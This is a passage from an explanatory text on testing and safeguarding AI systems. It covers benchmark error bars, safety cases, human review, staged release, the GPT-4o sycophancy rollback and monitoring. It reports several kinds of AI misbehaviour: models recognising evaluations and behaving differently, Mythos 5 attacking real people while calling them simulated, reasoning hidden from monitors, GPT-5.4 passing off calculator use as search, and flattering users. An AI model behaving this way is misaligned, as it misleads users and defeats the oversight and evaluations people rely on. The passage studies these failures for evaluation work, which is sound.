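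Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for where in each city its cars drive, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day, and none of its current cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The miles also combine many software releases, so they are weaker evidence about the current release. These limitations seem unlikely to erase an 82% reduction in the places Waymo has measured, but they are a much better reason to doubt that the same figure would hold on a snowy rural road.

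### Error bars for language models

Developers often report a language model's benchmark score as a percentage without a margin of error. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 independent questions correctly, its 90% score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 88.1% to 91.9%.

But benchmark questions often come in groups. If the 1,000 questions consist of ten about each of 100 passages, a model that misreads one passage will probably get several answers wrong. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 1,000 questions provide about as much information as 182 independent ones. The interval widens to between 85.6% and 94.4%, so the model may not meet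 a threshold of 88% that it seemed to have met. The same correction applies when a study tests both eyes of each patient. With a correlation of 0.5, 98 diseased eyes from 49 patients provide only about as much information as 65 independent ones.

Dependence between test cases is most misleading in tests for rare failures. A model that refuses 3,000 harmful requests in a row appears to have a failure rate below 0.1%. But if testers produced those requests by rewording 30 originals, and the model treats every rewording alike, the results only show that the failure rate is below about 10%.

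Dependence between results can also make a comparison more precise, as when two models answer the same questions and testers compare them question by question. Suppose one model scores 90% and the other 92% on 1,000 independent questions. If each answered a separate set, the two-point difference would have a standard error of 1.3 points and could easily be luck. If they answered the same set and disagreed on only 40 questions, with the second model right on 30 and the first on ten, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and the second model would very probably be better on questions of this kind.

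All these intervals account only for chance in which questions the testers drew, not for grading mistakes. They also apply only to requests like those in the test, and a user trying to make the model misbehave will choose other kinds.

### Models that recognise tests

The calculations also assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. This is safe enough for the retinal model, which cannot distinguish a volunteer's photograph from a patient's. It is less safe for large language models, which can often distinguish a test from real use, or at least produce written reasoning that mentions they may be in a test.

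*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. Neo Research had similar findings for two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

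A model that behaved well only when it was being tested could pass any number of tests. Three thousand tests without a failure would put an upper limit on its failure rate in testing, but its failure rate in use would remain almost unknown, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

It is harder to establish how often this happens, because a model can consider that a task may be a test without acting differently as a result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. The evaluations covered long tasks in which a model working as an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better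 when they suspected a test.

Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling a model what the evaluation was for raised its success rate substantially if the stated purpose was correct, and lowered it substantially if the purpose was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between evaluation and real use. A model that recognises a test can therefore score higher or lower than it would in real use, so testers can't correct the score by subtracting a standard amount.

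Testers shouldn't excuse a failure because the model thought nobody real was involved. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

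Most measurements of test recognition rely on what models write while they reason, and that record is becoming less complete. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The hardest problems that any model had solved this way in AISI's earlier tests would take the student about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could presumably recognise a test without mentioning it.

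### Replaying real conversations

One response is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes such a method. The company takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes identifying details, deletes the model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then count how often the new replies show each kind of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. OpenAI uses these rates to forecast how often the released model will behave the same way. After release, it runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts.

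In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026. For one of the models, GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers report that they froze these forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

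Across the models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before, did so in 7 of 13.

Some errors were far larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for this behavior was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. An error of a factor of 1.5 might be tolerable if the forecast is well below the threshold, but a factor of 21 would make nearly any margin useless. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect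 the main cause was that they generated the replies with a different process from the one used for real traffic, a mismatch they have since corrected. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Another test compared the method with the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no more accurate on average. Many rates barely changed between those models, which made the assumption fairly accurate. Where a rate did change by at least half, the simulation was closer in eight of 11 cases, and those are the cases a release decision depends on. But a developer that expects a minor update may learn little from running the simulation.

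Simulating traffic by replaying conversations seems to solve much of the problem of models recognising tests. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests. It identified conventional tests almost every time, apparently from cues such as exam-style questions.

OpenAI is fairly open about the method's limits. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations may not resemble what people will ask of a more capable model. The graders also depend partly on the model's written reasoning. The sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply best to other users' conversations without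 attachments.

Agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and use live services, and an unreleased model could do real damage. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 records of its employees' work. An automated judge that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the method again before releasing that model in September.

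Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough check on a developer's claims, at least for ordinary chat.

### Evidence from design

When a failure is common and does moderate harm, a well-planned test may be enough to show whether the threshold is met. For example, testing the retinal model on a few hundred patients can show whether it catches 85% of cases in the clinic. When the harm is rare and severe, or the system may behave differently under test, no practical number of tests is enough. The developer then needs reasons to expect safe behaviour other than the lack of failures so far.

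Engineers in older industries set out those reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For the retinal model, one claim might be that blurred photographs will almost never lead to a wrong result. The argument would be that the camera software rejects any photograph below a set sharpness. The evidence would be the software's design and a test in which it rejected all of 300 deliberately blurred photographs.

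By the 3/n rule, the software lets through at most about 1% of such photographs. If 5% of the programme's photographs are blurred, at most 0.05% of all photographs will be blurred ones that reach the model. Showing the same thing with randomly chosen photographs would take about 6,000 of them, with no blurred ones reaching the model. Testing with deliberately blurred photographs takes far fewer, but it assumes that deliberate blur resembles real blur and that the 5% figure is right. A good safety case states such assumptions so that somebody can check them.

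Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that safety cases for the most advanced AI models tend to treat a finished model as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it. Aerospace engineers also run tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its development. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to show similarly how they chose training methods to limit a danger, and to keep updating the argument until they retire the system.

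Evidence about design is weaker for large AI models than for aircraft. As Lee and colleagues point out, nobody writes a large model's behaviour line by line to a specification. Developers discover many of its abilities after training, and a supplier can change a model without the knowledge of the company whose product relies on it. An engineer can calculate the load at which a wing will break, but a developer can't yet calculate from a training method how often a model will deceive its users. Testing is also weakest for these models. Together, these weaknesses seem to be a reason for more caution about releasing the models, but a poor reason to ignore their design.

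Good procedures don't guarantee a good system either. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outside assessors examine both how a team built a system and how well it performs, because each gives only partial evidence of quality. They don't try to prove that better procedures cause better results, which they acknowledge would take long studies across many fields. Feakins and colleagues also describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided.

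When a model is tested also affects what the tests can show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's employees. Its business is evaluating models, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an evaluator who arrives a few days before release can't examine decisions that the developer made months earlier.

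Before a software release carries passengers, Waymo uses internal approval guidelines and a safety case to decide whether it is safe enough. It then uses the crash record to check whether that process works. If its cars had crashed as often as human drivers do, Waymo would have learned from the record that the safety case was flawed, however persuasive it seemed.

Testing is also a very effective way to show that a system is unsafe. The 3/n rule works in reverse, so a failure that occurs in 1% of cases has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 independent tests. If the retinal model caught only 70% of cases, a trial with 98 diseased patients would almost certainly reveal the low detection rate. A developer can learn this in a few weeks, before any patient relies on the result.

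## Safeguards for the errors that remain

A retinal model that meets a threshold of 85% sensitivity may still miss up to 15% of people with the disease. Safeguards deal with the mistakes that the threshold still allows.

A developer can often trade model accuracy against safeguards. Suppose the community programme can keep its present model, which misses 10% of people with the disease, and pay for a second check that catches 80% of the misses. Or it can buy a better model that misses 5% and use it without a check. The weaker model with the check is safer, because it leaves 2% of people with the disease undiagnosed rather than 5%.

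How much human review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A gap like this can arise when one system's confidence scores better predict its mistakes, so reviewers spend less time on work that was already correct.

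### The main kinds of safeguard

The simplest safeguard is not to use a system on cases it is likely to get wrong. In a breast screening study in Aberdeen, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI did not read 10.4% of the examinations sent to it because of its exclusion criteria. A restriction like this is safe only if someone reads the excluded images. The study also had an unplanned exclusion. Old code ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so images from 29.1% of the women never reached the AI.

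A system can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. Among 1,000 clinic patients, the retinal model makes 100 mistakes (20 misses and 80 false alarms). Suppose it hands over the 200 photographs with the least certain scores, and these include 60 of the mistakes. Its error rate on the other 800 falls to 5%, but nobody reviews the 40 mistakes among them. Google raises this objection in its 2019 paper, calling the idea of a human fail-safe a fallacy in many cases. People can seldom check everything, so they check the low-confidence cases and miss the high-confidence mistakes.

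Fixed limits use separate software or equipment to block any action outside a set range, such as a dose above a maximum, regardless of the model's confidence. They work well when engineers can describe the dangerous actions in advance. They do little for the retinal model, because a wrong referral looks the same as a right one. Engineers can also lose a limit without noticing if they reuse a system's software without the equipment that enforced the limit.

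A fallback is a simpler system that takes over when the main one fails. It usually performs worse, but people understand it better. Switching everything off is not always a safe fallback. For example, Google says that turning off an AI monitoring system without a credible replacement could make the public less safe.

People can review a system's decisions before they take effect, or override the system while it runs. Review suits slow decisions such as referrals. An override is useful only if someone notices the problem and has time to act.

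Rolling back an update restores the earlier version of the model. Suppose the community programme screens 500 people a day, ten of whom have the disease, and a faulty update raises the model's miss rate from 10% to 30%, so that it misses two more people each day. If staff take 30 days to notice and two hours to restore the old version, about 60 more people go home undiagnosed. A faster rollback would help almost none of them, because nearly all the delay is in noticing the fault. The programme needs a record of which version analysed each photograph so that it can find those people again.

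### Google's cooling controller

Google's data centres use several of these safeguards together. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators applied them by hand. The operators found this too much work, so the companies developed a version that controls the equipment directly.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, cloud software collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software chooses the actions that should use the least energy within its safety limits and sends them to the data centre, where a local control system checks them again before carrying them out.

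Gamble and Gao list the same eight safety mechanisms as Google's 2019 paper. Both describe most of the mechanisms in a single line each, so the right-hand column below is partly inference.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The software discards actions in which it has low confidence | Actions whose effects the model can't predict well |
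| Two-layer verification | The cloud software checks actions against the operators' limits, and the local system checks them against its own | Unsafe choices by the model, or a fault in the first check |
| Continuous monitoring | Software checks that the AI is keeping within the safety limits | Actions that passed both checks but had unexpected effects |
| Automatic failover | Control passes to a neutral state after a violation | Further harm while staff investigate |
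| Smooth transfer | The changeover avoids sudden changes | Shocks to the equipment from the failover itself |
| Constant communication | The cloud software and the data centre stay in contact | Control based on old readings or old instructions |
| Rules and heuristics | Conventional on-site control takes over when AI control ends | A data centre with no working cooling control |
| Human override | Operators can end AI control at any time, and their commands take priority | Problems that no automatic check covers |

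Suppose the model proposes switching off two cooling units on a mild morning. If its training data includes few similar mornings, the software should discard the action for low confidence. Otherwise, the action still has to meet both the operators' limits and the local limits, which might require a minimum number of units to stay on. If it meets those limits but the temperature then rises too far, the monitor should trigger the failover so that the on-site rules can take over the cooling.

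Gamble and Gao report that Google also kept the controller within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some energy savings for safety and reliability. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from about 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They attribute the growth to additional data and say that Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

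DeepMind and Google later tried a related approach at two commercial sites with Trane Technologies, which makes building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller had limits on its actions and on future sensor readings, such as a maximum temperature. Engineers can guarantee the limits on actions because the software never issues a command outside them. Keeping sensor readings within their limits depends on the model's predictions, so the engineers added a safety margin and had the existing controller take over when no safe action remained. The temperature can still exceed its limit if the predictions are wrong by more than the margin, so a system like this also needs monitoring.

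The data-centre design seems sound, but both accounts of it come from the companies that built it. Neither account includes the number of failovers or how long they took. The eight mechanisms may also be less independent than they appear. A temperature sensor that reads two degrees too low could cause errors in the model, both layers of verification and the monitor at once, unless some of them use different sensors.

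### When layers fail together

The 2% figure for the retinal model and its second check is 0.10 × 0.20, which assumes that the two fail independently.

Now suppose half of the model's misses come from photographs so blurred that the second check can't find the disease either. These misses, 5% of people with the disease, get past both layers. The check catches 80% of the other 5%, leaving 1%, so 6% remain in total. If m is the model's miss rate, s the share of its misses that defeat both layers, and c the check's catch rate on the rest,

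remaining misses = m × (s + (1 − s) × (1 − c))

With half the failures shared, the weaker model with a check leaves 6% undiagnosed, which is worse than the 5% left by the better model alone. Hiring better graders would barely help, because even a perfect second check would leave 5%. Retaking the blurred photographs would help much more, leaving about 2% if the retakes made the disease visible in four out of five of those cases.

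In practice, second checks can be far from independent. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was either another radiologist or a commercial AI system. Across 368 readings of breasts with cancer, the first readers missed the cancer in 52 and the second readers found it in 323, or 88%. If the two had failed independently, the second readers would have caught about 46 of the 52 misses, but they caught only 20. In 13 other readings, they dismissed a cancer that the first reader had found, so the second reading reduced the misses only from 52 to 45.

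Some cancers are hard for anyone to see, which probably explains part of this. The second readers also saw the first reader's marks, and may have felt reassured when an image had none. Cancer was far more common in the sample than in ordinary screening, and several radiologists read the same images, so the exact rates may differ in a clinic.

The rule for combining two readings also affects the number of misses and false alarms. In this study, the second reader's decision was final. If a flag from either reader had been enough to recall a woman, the same readings would have produced 32 misses instead of 45, but 449 false alarms instead of 256.

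Evaluators should therefore measure a safeguard's catch rate on cases that the main system got wrong. In the blurred-photograph example, a grader who finds 80% of disease in readable photographs catches only 40% of the model's misses.

### How well people catch a system's mistakes

People who check an automated system tend to rely on it too much and discount evidence that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

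In some experiments, AI errors made human readers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. In another experiment in the review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Both experiments included far more AI errors than readers would meet in practice, and the radiologists' decisions had no consequences for patients, so Sánchez treats the results as signals rather than estimates for routine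 screening.

Doctors can make the same mistake with written advice. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and chose the right leading diagnosis 76.1% of the time, against 90.5%. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. The course didn't prevent the effect, but the trial can't show whether training reduced it because there was no untrained group.

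Reviewers often can't tell when their own checks are inadequate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote software. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. Better displays don't necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of showing an agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

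Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked supposed AI readings of greenhouse gas figures in company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. They made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure themselves, so a form that makes it tedious to disagree can weaken a safeguard. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. This is only limited evidence against Google's suggestion of rewarding reviewers for each error they find, because the bonus was small and wasn't paid per error.

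Automation bias varies in strength. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did work that resembled their jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave people wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. Cadets at the US military academy had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

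A Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women provides the best evidence that people and AI can work well together. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared standard reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, and Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

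This result is compatible with the eye-tracking study. Radiologists may do worse on the cancers that AI misses but still find more cancer overall if the AI misses few and draws their attention to many others. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in such tasks because a radiologist can quickly inspect a marked area, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits Beck's experiment, in which people caught the errors that were easy to check.

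Reviewers also do better when they know where to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors, half saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. However, the researchers had planted the errors, and the ratings may help less with real errors if all the models make the same mistake. In Sossavi's study, telling second readers whether the first reader was a person or an AI raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Google also suggests hiding the system's answer until the reviewer has reached a conclusion. This should make the two judgements more independent, but it takes longer because the reviewer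 has to do the whole task.

The community programme has a harder problem because only two of the 884 people whom the model does not refer have the disease. A grader checking these people's photographs could go days without seeing a case, and people tend to judge differently when they are looking for something rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that this can push many reviewers towards the same errors, so adding more reviewers may not cancel them out.

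Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that people need when they override it or take over from it. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When they worked without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so something else may have caused the drop.

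### Thresholds for the safeguards

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), as quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

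More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled during a power outage, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the same event that stalled the cars may also have made help harder to reach.

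A human-help safeguard therefore needs a maximum response time and enough capacity to meet it when requests surge. Suppose each of 1,500 cars normally asks for help once every five hours, and each request takes a remote worker one minute. Five workers can handle the resulting 300 requests an hour, and ten provide a comfortable reserve. If a blackout makes every car ask twice an hour, 3,000 requests arrive each hour and the ten workers can answer only 600. Waymo told the city that it had since adjusted its driving software and set up a system for prioritising problems, but its representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

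The time limit depends on how quickly harm follows a failure. If servers overheat ten minutes after cooling stops, and the monitor can take five minutes to detect the fault, the fallback has to restore cooling within the remaining five. Operators can test whether it does by triggering the fallback deliberately.

The minimum catch rate follows from the threshold for the whole service. If the community programme can leave no more than 4% of people with the disease undiagnosed, and the model misses 10%, the second check must catch at least 60% of the model's misses.

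Safeguards also need a maximum false-stop rate, the share of sound decisions that they wrongly block or reverse. Google warns that people come to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. Unnecessary stops also cause harm. Suppose a grader catches 80% of the two misses among the 884 unreferred people, or 1.6 cases on average, but also refers 5% of the 882 healthy ones. That adds 44 false alarms, about 28 for each case found. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier calculation, the check does more harm than good. Even before counting wages, it is worthwhile only if the grader wrongly refers fewer than about 3.4% of the healthy people. If shared failures cut the catch rate to 40%, that limit falls to about 1.7%.

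Measuring the catch rate in ordinary use would take a long time, because the model misses only two people per 1,000. Collecting 50 misses would mean examining 25,000 people and having specialists identify the cases. The programme could instead mix photographs of disease that the model missed in earlier tests into the grader's work. If the grader catches fewer than 60% of them, the programme will know that the check is too weak before having to rely on it.

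## Keeping thresholds in force at release and afterwards

A failed test protects patients only if someone can and will delay the release. Under Microsoft's 2022 Standard, internal reviewers have that power. A stricter arrangement would give it to someone who doesn't answer to the product team, and would block release by default whenever a system misses a criterion.

Suppose the retinal model must reach 85% specificity but reaches only 82%. Its developers could retrain it and retest it on new patients. If one old camera causes most of the false alarms, they could exclude that camera from the operating conditions and test the narrower version. They could also argue that 85% was the wrong figure. In the specialist clinic they might be right, because a lower cut-off with 80% specificity did more good there in the earlier calculation. But they shouldn't be able to decide that alone, a week before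 launch, without a written reason.

### Releasing in stages

A system that passes its tests can still fail in ordinary use, so developers often release it in stages. The community programme might first run a new version of the model in the background, where it would score every photograph while staff act only on the old version's results. Specialists would review the cases where the two versions disagree. The programme could then use the new version for a small share of patients, and later for everyone.

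The faulty update in the earlier example raises the miss rate from 10% to 30% and leaves about 60 more people undiagnosed in 30 days. If only 5% of the 500 people screened each day are screened with the update, a 30-day stage covers 750 people, about 15 of whom have the disease. Specialists could examine all 750, so that nobody loses a diagnosis because of the fault.

With only fifteen cases, however, a rule that stops the rollout at four misses would stop the faulty update about 70% of the time and a sound one about 6% of the time. Doubling the stage to 1,500 people and raising the limit to six misses would stop the faulty update about 92% of the time. At £100 an examination, the larger stage would cost an extra £75,000.

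A first stage also reveals only the problems that somebody measures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. It can irritate people, and it may also encourage their anger, doubts or impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems, describes the checks that came before the release.

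| Check | Result | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good | Favoured release |
| Safety tests, mostly for misuse by malicious users | Passed | Could have blocked release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked the model | Favoured release, and prevailed |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Overruled |
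| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process | None |

The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People often enjoy flattery, so these measures were poorly suited to detecting too much of it. OpenAI had also used the same ratings as an additional reward signal in training. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

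*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a more pointed account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In the trial, users of the winning version were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that this version prolonged conversations and validated the user too readily. According to three employees, the team set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company overruled a more specific warning than its post-mortem suggests.

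OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It watched early use over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that the last couple of updates were at fault. Going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback is safe only if the older version meets the threshold that the newer one failed, and OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test to check this.

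In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help, but users can stay satisfied with a sycophantic model for months. In its second post-mortem, OpenAI went further and committed to consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality problems, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and, in some cases, to let users opt in to a trial and give feedback before launch.

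Later practice supports part of this. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. By 2026 OpenAI was also using the replayed conversations described earlier to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release, so it now measures much more of what it had missed.

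There is less evidence that a bad measurement would stop a launch. The post-mortems don't specify a level of sycophancy that would block a release, and neither they nor the Times investigation describes OpenAI later cancelling a launch because of a model's personality. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

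### What to monitor, and when the answers arrive

OpenAI learned of the April problem within days because users complained loudly. Less visible harms can go unnoticed if nobody looks for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company's investigators were then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. When OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people.

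The community programme could start by monitoring the model's inputs, such as the sharpness of photographs, the mix of cameras and the ages of patients. Staff can check these the same day, without waiting for a diagnosis. If the photographs become blurrier on average, the model is receiving worse images, although it may not yet be making more mistakes.

The model's outputs are also available immediately. A sudden fall in the referral rate might mean that the model has stopped recognising some cases, or that healthier people are coming to be screened. The programme needs confirmed outcomes to tell which, and these take longer. If referred patients wait eight weeks to see a specialist, the results for January's referrals are complete only at the end of March. Early results can also mislead, because hospitals that see urgent patients first will confirm an unusually high share of the first cases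 they see. The programme should therefore compare each month's patients at the same length of time after referral.

Patients whom the model doesn't refer usually get no confirmed outcome. The programme would have to give a random sample of them a full examination and combine the results over many months, because missed cases are rare. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) therefore treats monitoring as the statistical problem of estimating the risk that a system is breaking a stated requirement when some of the evidence is late, noisy or missing.

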